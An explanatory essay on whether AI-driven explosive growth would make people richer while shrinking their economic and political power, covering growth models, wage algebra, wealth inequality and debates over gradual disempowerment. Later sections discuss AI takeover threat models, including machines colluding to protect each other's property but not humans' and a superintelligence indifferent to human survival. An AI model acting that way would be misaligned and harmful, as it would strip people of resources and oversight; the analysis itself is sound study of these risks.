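# Would explosive AI-driven growth leave humans better off even as their relative power shrinks?

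## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence may come to do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. Economists' models of this find that output could grow many times faster than it does today, while the share of income that people earn from work shrinks towards zero. Whether people would gain from this is a separate question. Suppose that after such a change a woman has five times her present income. She eats well, lives somewhere pleasant and gets medical care that nobody can buy now. But she has no job, because machines do everything she could do and do it better, and the people who run companies and ministries have little reason to ask what she thinks. The disagreement is about whether she is better off than she is today.

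The answer seems to depend on whether one looks at people's income or their power, and separate research covers each. On income, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the main growth models of full automation, in which machines can do every kind of work that people do for pay. The paper was revised in September 2025 and published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. On power, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people whose work nobody needs lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

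### Shares and amounts

The labor share is the part of national income that people receive for their work, as wages, salaries or benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital (machines, chips, software, buildings) and of natural resources. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power, and $60 goes to the bakers and $40 to the owner of the ovens and the shop, the labor share is 60 percent. Kulveit and colleagues say the labor share of the whole economy has been about 60 percent for more than a century. But in the United States it fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to the official statistics in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026).

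The labor share is easily confused with workers' total pay, which is that share multiplied by output. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while the labor share falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. Total pay rises from 60 to 100, so workers earn two-thirds more despite their smaller share. If the share falls to 3 percent instead, they earn 30, half of what they earned before, in an economy ten times the size.

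*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearer-term and less drastic case. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and labor's share of output falls from 60 percent to 45 percent. If output without AI is set at 100, workers as a group receive 45 percent of 132, or a little over 59. If their share would otherwise have stayed at 60 percent, that is about what they would have earned anyway, and the entire gain goes to the owners of capital. The scenario is an illustration, and the paper gives no probability for it.

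### When machines replace people and when they help them

How far the labor share falls depends on how easily capital can replace people. At one extreme the two are perfect substitutes, meaning one can replace the other at a fixed rate. In a warehouse where one robot does the job of one human picker, 100 people working alongside 900 robots do a tenth of the work. If the owner buys another 1,000 robots, the people do a twentieth. Their share shrinks because the total has grown, though each person still moves as many boxes as before. No picker can charge more than a robot costs.

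Taxis that need drivers are the opposite case. If a city with 1,000 drivers and 1,000 cars buys another 1,000 cars, it gets no extra rides. Cars become cheap to rent, so drivers keep more of each fare. Economists call cars and drivers gross complements when, as here, adding capital lowers capital's share of income.

When people and machines are gross substitutes, accumulating capital raises capital's share of income. But an individual worker may still gain if the two are not interchangeable, as they would be in the limiting case of perfect substitutes. A translation agency might spend a growing share of its budget on software while each remaining translator, who now corrects machine drafts, handles ten times as many pages and earns more as a result.

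The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. Inputs are gross substitutes when it is above one. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves, for one such model, that more AI capital lowers the labor share if and only if the elasticity between AI and labor exceeds one. Wages fall only above a second, higher threshold. In the paper's worked example, 10 percent more AI capital raises output by about 1.38 percent and the wage by about 0.35 percent. Because the wage grows more slowly than output, the labor share falls by roughly 1 percent even though workers earn more.

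Trammell and Korinek accept evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as a whole is currently no higher than one. They reserve the term "transformative AI" for AI that would make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own.

### Explosive growth

Output per person in rich countries has grown by about 2 percent a year, which doubles it every 35 years. Explosive growth is many times faster and may still be accelerating. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, a rate that doubles output in about five years.

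Such fast growth could come from robots that build robots. If each robot makes one copy of itself a year, one robot becomes two, then four, then eight, then 16. That is already very fast, though the growth rate is constant. If the technology also improves, the growth rate itself can keep rising, and growth eventually outpaces any constant rate. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year, triples in the second, and so on, so one robot becomes two, then six, then 24, then 120.

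Human workers cannot multiply like that, so they limit how fast production can grow as long as it needs them. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes labor as the bottleneck of the industrial age and credits its scarcity with the rise in wages that lifted living standards in advanced economies to about twenty times their pre-industrial level. Machines that remove this bottleneck would let growth explode, but they would also end the scarcity that has so far raised wages as the economy grew.

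### What the growth economists claim

Trammell and Korinek's central result is that if AI makes capital a gross substitute for labor in production, growth accelerates dramatically and the labor share falls towards zero. They call this result robust because it follows under almost any standard assumptions. They work through one exception, in which machines freely build more machines but labor still receives a constant share of the income from producing consumer goods. They set it aside as a special case. If AI automates only research and development, the effects are less certain, and growth might explode or only pick up somewhat.

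Trammell and Korinek are much less sure about wages. They conclude that pay could rise or fall, because output explodes while labor's share of it collapses. The outcome depends on how much natural resources matter to production, whether new technology mainly improves machines or human work, and whether doubling every input doubles output. Even if labor's share falls toward zero, the total amount paid to workers would not necessarily do the same. Motor vehicles long ago took over most of the work horses did, yet real spending on horses has since gone up and down without approaching zero.

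They never predict that people will be better off. They give no probabilities for their scenarios, and their conclusion includes both an era of prosperity that frees people from drudgery and the possibility of humanity's "final chapter". A firm forecast of wages wouldn't settle whether people will be better off either, because someone whose income grew fivefold could be getting it from shares, land or a government payment. A labor share near zero means that nearly all income goes to owners, but it doesn't determine who the owners are.

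The gains from explosive growth might not go to people at all. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a scenario in which human thinking stops being essential to production and growth accelerates, but the AI itself captures a growing share of the economy and all of the additional growth. This is an extreme case in one model, not a forecast, but it shows that explosive growth is logically compatible with no human gain. Anyone who expects people to benefit therefore needs a premise about ownership or transfers as well as one about growth.

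### Losing influence while growing richer

Kulveit and colleagues begin roughly where the growth models end, with an economy that runs without human work. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests because they depended on human participation, and that this link breaks once machines replace the human participants. Their argument involves neither a sudden takeover nor a plot among machines.

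The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people keep "significant wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms" but lose their share of influence. Under absolute disempowerment, they lose so much that they struggle to meet basic needs. The paper makes the same distinction for culture and the state, where absolute disempowerment threatens basic freedoms as well as living standards.

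In a hypothetical version of the milder outcome, people own the whole economy at the start, and their wealth then grows fivefold while the economy grows a thousandfold. Each of them is five times richer, but together they now own half of one percent of the economy and have almost no influence over what it produces and for whom.

The woman in the opening case is relatively disempowered in this sense. Showing that growth would make people far richer does not contradict Kulveit and colleagues, because relative disempowerment already allows for large material gains. The dispute is over their further claim that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and end in an existential catastrophe, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A critic who accepts the falling labor share but rejects that conclusion has to explain why people with little influence could stay rich for a long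 time.

### Three meanings of "better off"

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using "better off" to mean three different things. The simplest is consumption, which is what the woman can buy and use, including medicine and free time. By that measure, she ends up far better off than she is today.

She may also care about security, meaning how far she can count on this continuing. Her income could come from shares she owns, a monthly payment that a legislature can cut, or the goodwill of a company. All three could buy her the same life this year, but they differ in what happens when somebody else wants the money. An employee a firm needs can threaten to leave, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has a stake in its citizens having jobs. A woman whose work nobody needs can't make that threat and would have to rely on property law, her vote, or other people's decency.

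Influence is a person's part in deciding how her society runs. People may value it for its own sake, which is why many would refuse a comfortable life under a kind dictator. It also helps them protect everything else they have, so they can't simply trade it for consumption. A person who gives up influence for a higher income may then be unable to protect that income.

The growth models deal almost entirely with consumption, but the economists acknowledge the political danger that the models omit. Korinek and colleagues say that their framework leaves out political economy, and that if AI raises output while displacing work, the ways people receive resources may have to change. Korinek also warns that rising inequality could erode democracy, which would then increase inequality further. Some of the disagreement would remain whatever the evidence showed, because two people who agreed on every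 fact about the woman's life could still differ on how much her income matters compared with her lack of a say.

### Whether plenty would be enough

Even if she were rich, secure and properly represented, she would still have to find something to do that seemed worth doing, because work, as Korinek points out, is the main use of time for adults of working age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for a book on how superintelligent AI could go wrong, takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth. Human effort then serves no practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental".

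The loss of jobs is the easier half of the problem. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could fill that gap with the arts, sport, nature, games and conversation. But people pursue most leisure partly for practical reasons, and those reasons would disappear too. People would have no practical reason to exercise if tiny machines could condition their bodies during sleep, or to study if an AI could edit new skills straight into their brains.

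Bostrom nonetheless argues that such lives could hold enough pleasure, beauty and absorbing challenge to make up for any shortage of meaning. AI could design difficult tasks for people to take on, which he calls "artificial purpose". People already choose unnecessary difficulty when they climb Everest, since, as Scott Alexander observes in his *Book Review*, they could hire a helicopter.

Bostrom also disputes that there must be a shortage. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life is one directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and people whose every effort is redundant produce none. Bostrom answers that a person can be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that a utopia would offer more opportunity for this than the present world does.

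Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against one another. Bostrom suggests that rich experience may compensate for lost meaning, but showing that it does would require an account of how different sources of value add up to a good life, and the book doesn't give one. The objection seems right, and it means Bostrom can conclude only that plenty might be enough.

That whole argument depends on the assumption that people govern the new world well, which sets aside what worries Kulveit and colleagues. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post on *Deep Utopia*, finds it "quite unlikely" that creatures like us would long stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world. If he is right, few people will ever face Bostrom's problem in its pure form. The dispute over explosive growth depends on two earlier questions. How large would people's incomes be once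 machines can do their jobs? And could people keep those incomes when nobody depends on their work?

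## What growth models say about wages and ownership income

A few lines of algebra show why full automation would push labor's share of income towards zero but could either raise or lower wages.

### From output to wages

Let Y be output, K the stock of capital and L the number of workers, with A and B measuring how productive each unit of capital and each worker is. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, Trammell and Korinek write output as

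Y = AK + BL

People contribute BL of this output, so the labor share is BL/(AK + BL), which goes to zero as the number of machines grows. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is B. It doesn't depend on K, so it rises only if workers themselves become more productive.

For less extreme cases economists use a substitution parameter, ρ. It equals 1 for perfect substitutes and lies between 0 and 1 for gross but imperfect ones. Today it is zero or below. The general formula is

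Y = (a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight of capital in production. If only capital grows or improves, the wage rises in proportion to Y^(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, a hundredfold rise in output therefore raises wages tenfold, even as the labor share drops from, say, 60 percent to 6. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Newcomers with the same mix of skills as the natives leave wages unchanged once investment has caught up. If their skills differ, the natives' total pay goes up, though some natives lose.

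Natural resources make the outlook for workers worse, because machines can't make more land and each new machine has less of it to work with. Suppose land always receives 5 percent of income, a little more than natural resources receive now. Long-run growth is then g_A/(1 − α), where g_A is the rate of technological progress and α is the share of income going to inputs that the economy can accumulate. The formula divides by 1 − α because better technology raises output, and some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. Before automation, α is capital's share, about 33 percent. Afterwards it is 95 percent, because machines can replace workers. Growth rises about thirteenfold, for example from 2 percent a year to about 27 percent.

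Wages benefit much less. If all progress goes into capital, the wage now moves in proportion to Y^(1 − ρ/α), so it rises only if ρ is below 0.95. Under perfect substitution it falls towards zero. These are the wages the two formulas give after output has risen a hundredfold, as multiples of the starting wage:

| Substitution between capital and labor | No fixed factor | Land receives 5% of income |
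|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 10 | 8.9 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| ρ = 1 (perfect substitutes) | 1.0 | 0.78 |

Wages fall towards zero extremely slowly here, halving only after output has grown about 500,000-fold. With a larger land share of 20 percent, wages would lose two-thirds of their value by the time output had grown a hundredfold. Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is far off, partly because people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface.

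Workers can end up worse off even when land is plentiful, because they need equipment and investors may prefer to buy robots. Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which robots work alone in one sector and people work with equipment in another. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector, doubling the robots' efficiency draws enough capital out of that sector to cut wages by about 29 percent, unless human productivity rises too.

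### Wages on the way to full automation

Automation has so far proceeded task by task, which tends to help workers. When machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, the same people concentrate on the other half, and abundant capital makes their work more valuable. Consistent with this, *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that a lower labor share would raise the average wage in all twelve rich countries studied, and that the decline in the labor share accounts for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But those economies still needed workers, so their history can't show what happens when no human tasks remain.

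In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh fit a task model to economic data and let the automated share of tasks reach 100 percent. In the model, wages rise, then collapse and stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust but not the collapse. They show that two versions of the model can fit past data equally well but imply different wages after full automation, because nobody can directly observe how much of past growth came from making workers more productive.

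Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful. He values workers by the computing power it would take to do their work. If the computing power needed to do an accountant's work for a year rents for $80,000, no firm will pay her more than that, but firms will compete to hire her at close to that price because she frees the computers for other work. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, but it pays less than the computing power to do it would cost, because otherwise firms would automate it too. Restrepo finds that average wages stay above their level before full automation, while the labor share goes to zero as computing power grows. On a high estimate, all human brains together perform fewer than 10^28 operations a second, and he cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54.

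The accountant's wage depends on how much it costs to replace her with computing. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing and the amount each job requires both settle at constants. If cheaper chips or better programs instead cut the cost of replacing her from $80,000 to $800, her wage falls with it. Matthew Barnett, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), argues that standard economics doesn't rule this out. Comparative advantage means that people will always have something worth trading, but what they get for it may not buy enough food. If artificial workers multiply faster than the land and other physical inputs that all workers need, each additional worker, human or artificial, adds less and less output.

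Horses are the usual precedent for workers replaced by machines. They too kept a comparative advantage in something, but once a tractor could do a job for less than the cost of a horse's hay, farmers stopped keeping horses for it. The analogy seems sound as a warning about wages, but it is much weaker as a forecast of incomes, because people, unlike horses, may own the machines that replace them. People can also choose to hire each other. Korinek conjectures that they will go on paying for human childcare, sport, art and religious services. But customers need money to pay for these services, so income from this work also depends on who owns the capital.

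### Living from ownership

Output that grows by 30 percent a year for 20 years rises about 190-fold. If people end up with only 2 percent of it, from wages, shares and land combined, they have 3.8 times today's total output. A share of about 0.5 percent would equal today's total. People as a group keep getting richer as long as their share shrinks by less than 23 percent a year, assuming, as these models do, that owners keep what they own.

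An average gain of 3.8 times could still leave many people with nothing. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel look at who owns capital now. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over time unless wars or redistribution interrupt it. They think that he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered its returns and raised wages, but that this correction stops working once machines replace labor.

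The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If all wealth became equally productive and wages vanished, the Gini index for income would rise to about 0.75, well above the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

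The real outcome could be even more unequal because people own different kinds of wealth. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help make chips or robots. Company shares should gain much more value, but 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022, and the index for public stock ownership is well over 0.9. Ownership of private firms is even more concentrated, and these firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen over time, since the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments.

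Their argument about poor countries may matter even more for whether humanity gains. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest because imported machines and methods made their underused labor more productive. Full automation would end that advantage. Countries' relative incomes would roughly reflect how much capital each had at the start, and someone without wealth in a poor country couldn't count on support funded by a rich neighbor's taxes.

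Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, though they accept that it would slow growth. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy. Unless capital can substitute perfectly for labor, Albrecht argues, the labor share reaches zero only if investors find it worthwhile to add capital forever. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a further 3 percent, every new machine has to earn 33 percent a year, however many already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent. This is a good reason to doubt that labor's share will fall to exactly zero, but a share of 20 or 30 percent would still be little comfort to people who own nothing.

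Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. Savers who insist on 5 percent after tax need 6.25 percent before a 20 percent tax. Fewer projects earn that much, so firms build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines earn less. This is a serious problem during the transition, which is his main concern. The objection doesn't apply at the limit of perfect substitution, where the wage is B whatever the size of the capital stock, so a tax that slowed accumulation wouldn't lower wages. Most people would also depend far more on the tax revenue than on their pay.

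### How soon growth could accelerate

The three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published with the Anthropic Institute in September 2026 assume that AI takes over office work while robots do not improve quickly. Their results for 2030 are:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
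| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme case, managers and office staff lose while electricians and builders gain, because physical work has become the bottleneck. Better robots could later take that gain away. The economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose, enough to compensate them, but the model has no mechanism for doing so.

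In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they call annual economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7 percent growth would double output in 15 years, while 16.6 percent would multiply it by ten in that time and by a hundred in 30 years.

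They argue that explosive growth needs five conditions to hold at once. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on the goods it makes cheap. Firms must invest and find buyers. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and AI must speed up research enormously. The spending condition looks hardest to meet. When machines make some things almost free, people spend more of their money on everything else, and slow progress there holds back total growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes a similar point with the O-ring theory, in which the part of a process that is hardest to replace limits the speed of the whole.

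But not all five conditions seem necessary. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth passes 15 percent even though faster research adds less than 1 percent to labor productivity. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. In the extreme scenario, AI also affects about 30 percent of tasks, so much of the disagreement seems to be about how quickly the economy could reach that point.

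Moll has bet on his view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if US output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. At those odds, both sides break even on average if the chance of such a year is 20 percent.

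Slower growth leaves people less room to lose income share. At 5 percent a year for 20 years, output rises only 2.7-fold, and people need 38 percent of it to match today's total output. Whether they would get that much depends on what slows growth. If the bottleneck is work that only people can do, their scarce labor also supports their wages. But an energy shortage or weak investment could slow growth without protecting jobs, and people might then lose much of their share before the economy grows enough to make up for it.

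### How much risk growth could justify

Faster growth might also carry a risk of human extinction. Charles Jones, a coauthor of the 2030 scenarios, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how large a risk would be worth taking. His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and when it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

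In a simplified, one-time version of the choice, suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it, so that life today counts as 6 and extinction as 0. Multiplying consumption by x adds ln x to that value if γ is 1, and 1 − 1/x if γ is 2. For the 3.8-fold gain in the earlier example, people would accept an extinction risk of up to 18 percent if γ is 1 and 11 percent if γ is 2. If they received the entire 190-fold gain, they would accept up to 47 percent and 14 percent, respectively. With γ at 2, they would reject any risk above one in seven, however much their consumption rose.

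Jones's fuller model has the same pattern. With γ at 1, large gains in consumption can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, while at 2 or more the acceptable risk is much smaller, even if growth becomes infinite. But he finds that if AI also made people live much longer, a cautious society might accept a considerably higher risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

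## Whether people could keep their wealth and political power

The growth models assume that owners keep whatever they own. In reality, this depends on courts, police and legislatures continuing to protect people whose work nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. They think these institutions serve ordinary people largely because the institutions need them.

### Why institutions serve people now

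A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and have to worry about coups and uprisings.

The economy caters to people for a similar reason. Shops sell the coffee people like because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Culture also depends on people, which limits the harm ideas can do. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can keep an ideology going by themselves, it could survive without living believers.

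People also steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, but AI weakens those methods as well. A strike can't hurt a firm with no human staff, and protest is less effective against a government that can use AI to detect unrest early and stop it.

Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI. If one company has managers review every decision and a rival lets AI decide in seconds, the rival wins the customers. A government that keeps human officers in charge may fear a neighbor that doesn't. Employment law adds to the pressure because firms must pay social security contributions and at least the minimum wage for people but not for software. Students who expect machines to take a job stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer trained people to hire.

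Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and so win laws and public support for more automation. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it supports people financially but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

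One of the paper's examples is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence policy and public attitudes. Yet governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the same links between business, government and public attitudes can also help correct harm. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the harmful effects to outweigh the corrective ones once people have lost their economic power, but they don't measure the strength of either.

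Parts of the argument are older. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warned in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society much better at pursuing measurable goals at the expense of goals it can't measure. In 2021 Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another until they need neither human workers nor human customers. By 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance, on top of other AI risks, that humanity would gradually hand over control of the Earth and die out as a result.

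*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume technological progress would continue uninterrupted while society broke down. This is a fair objection to any claim that the outcome is inevitable, but a breakdown severe enough to stop AI development would hardly leave people better off.

### When a small share becomes too small

Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways relative disempowerment could become absolute. AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might stop making goods for people because other customers pay more. Markets might become too fast and complicated for people to take part in or regulate.

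To test the first of these, suppose again that land receives 5 percent of all income, and let people's share of income be s. If people spent all their income on rent, they could rent s/0.05 of the world's land. Output cancels out, so growth doesn't help them rent more. In the earlier example, people become five times richer while their share of income falls to 0.5 percent. They could then rent at most 10 percent of the world's land, or 2 percent if they spent a fifth of their income on rent.

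Whether 2 percent would be enough depends on technology. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Farms today need far more sunlight than that because they turn so little of it into food, but cheap energy and better methods could close much of the gap. People as a group would probably go hungry only if their share fell much further, or if food production somehow failed to improve along with everything else, though individuals who own nothing would be in danger much sooner.

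A farmer who owns her field doesn't have to bid for land. She can refuse every offer, or sell at a price that has risen with the economy. Competition for land therefore mainly hurts tenants and people without property. Everyone would be absolutely disempowered only if owners lost their property too. Markets alone don't cause that, so the step from relative to absolute disempowerment depends on the political half of the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence, and points out that people routinely delegate decisions without losing those means.

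*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a different danger, in which AI agents pursue measurable targets and use up resources on activity that nobody has verified. If output rises from 100 to 1,000 but this activity consumes 950, only 50 remains for human consumption and new investment, even though measured GDP has grown tenfold. This regime would probably end in a sudden crash, with many interconnected agents failing at once. The model also has a stable regime, in which output grows fast enough to support both the agents and a large rise in human consumption.

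### Living like retirees

Hanson thinks people could do well without being needed. In *Retiring Humans*, he compares humanity's future to retirement. Younger people could kill retirees and take their savings, and he thinks they refrain partly because they have economic reasons to respect property, not only out of sympathy. In a post reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he likens living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she mostly needs the residents to be law-abiding. He argues that robots can't easily abandon the law that protects people if they also use it to keep the peace among themselves.

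The economist Bryan Caplan reaches a similar conclusion on Econlib. In his scenario, intelligent machines become so numerous that they earn only enough to keep running, while people live far better because they own land, capital and large numbers of robots. Some defenders of this view add that AI systems become obsolete too, so an AI that expects newer models to overtake it has a reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong rob the weak.

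These arguments work only if robbing humans would put everyone else's property at risk. One of Hanson's readers objected that robots could easily agree to protect each other's property but not humans', because humans are so plainly different from them. History supports this objection, since European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while they took Native American land.

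Researcher Carl Shulman points out in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024) that governments already redistribute a substantial part of national output. He argues that if output rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing it at the same rates, people would on average be hundreds of times richer. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that 1 percent of world output might be enough for everyone to live in luxury.

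Shulman expects democracies to redistribute more than they do now. A voter who could earn $500,000 a year from work but receive $100 million from a share of land and resource revenue would vote for the revenue. A government could raise it by auctioning natural resources, which would hardly discourage production. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* agrees that material comfort need not be the problem, but warns of a static society in which today's imbalances of power grow and then become permanent.

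The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all paid work, argue for reaching full automation quickly. They believe competition will eventually bring it about anyway, so delay only postpones the resulting wealth and medical progress. They say people who lost their wages could live on dividends, rents and government payments.

But this case shares a premise with the pessimists' case. If competition is so strong that no country can decline to automate, countries that spend heavily on people who produce nothing might also fall behind. Shulman gives the best answer, which is that spending a small enough share of a vast economy on these people would barely slow a country down. That would make supporting them affordable, but somebody would still have to want to do it.

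### Whether a superintelligence would leave people anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues against expecting AI to leave humanity alone because the solar system is so large. A superintelligence that surrounded the sun with solar panels would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

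Yudkowsky adds that people couldn't count on buying the sunlight either, because a superintelligence might get more from using it than from anything people could offer in exchange. This resembles Barnett's point about wages.

Shulman and Yudkowsky make different assumptions about what goals AI would pursue. Shulman's argument about income assumes that AI systems carry out the wishes of governments or owners, at least some of whom care about people. Yudkowsky assumes a superintelligence whose goals place no value on people, which would have a reason to let them die even if keeping them alive took a trivial amount of resources. The two could still agree on that amount, which Yudkowsky himself puts at 800 billion watts for everyone alive.

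An AI could also fall between these cases and care about people slightly. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Even a slight wish to spare people could therefore be enough to save them. Without that wish, the expansion would kill them. Yudkowsky's reply thus refutes the claim that abundance alone protects people, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be indifferent to them. He argues for that separately.

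### What economists take for granted

In February 2026 Kulveit criticized economists for applying assumptions about human economies to a world where those assumptions may fail. The first is that owners have secure property rights, which most models take for granted. But a share is often just an entry in a database, and it is worth something only while a state enforces the owner's claim. A forecast that people will live on dividends therefore assumes that whoever controls the state will keep enforcing those claims.

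The second assumption is that only humans consume. If AI systems own wealth and spend it on their own goals, part of recorded consumption benefits no person. The third is that people have fairly stable preferences that serve their own interests. Kulveit compares adults living among far more capable AI to a five-year-old living with her parents. Parents can often change what a child wants just by explaining the consequences, and the law protects children because adults could exploit this. Adults might come to need similar protection, and a model that measures their welfare by their choices would then be a poor guide.

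Kulveit adds that if an analysis rests on ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but they may not be, since a state that protects property well might also protect people from manipulation.

Kulveit's critique mainly weakens the inference that people would benefit. It does little to weaken the forecasts that growth will explode and labor's share will collapse, since both could come true in a world of AI consumers. Kulveit cites Trammell and Patel's essay as an example of the mistakes he criticizes, but he exempts Korinek, whom he considers the main example of an economist who avoids them. In 2018, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered the possibility that AI would make necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend their property. Imas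 acknowledged part of the problem in a June 2026 interview with Patel, saying that his and Trammell's models contain no political economy.

### Davidson's objections and Kulveit's reply

In his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from cheap copies may push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save, and governments could tax any surplus.

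In one scenario in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, AI captures all the additional growth and comes to own nearly all physical capital. Davidson sees no competitive pressure for that to happen, because an owner can let her AI invest without supervision and still keep the profits. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes special corporations for AI agents, concedes that these corporations would accumulate resources but argues that people could tax them and would still have the vote.

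Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of leading states and AI companies would lose control. If their AI is aligned, meaning it does what they want, it will warn them where events are heading and help them strike a deal. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A gradual process also leaves people time to respond, and once it has begun they will understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help them.

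Kulveit replies that an AI can be "aligned", in the sense of doing what its developer wants and approves of, without protecting humanity's long-term position, so gradual disempowerment can happen without AI disobeying. He expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the officials who nominally run it. If it served one official personally, the country would have moved from a republic towards a dictatorship.

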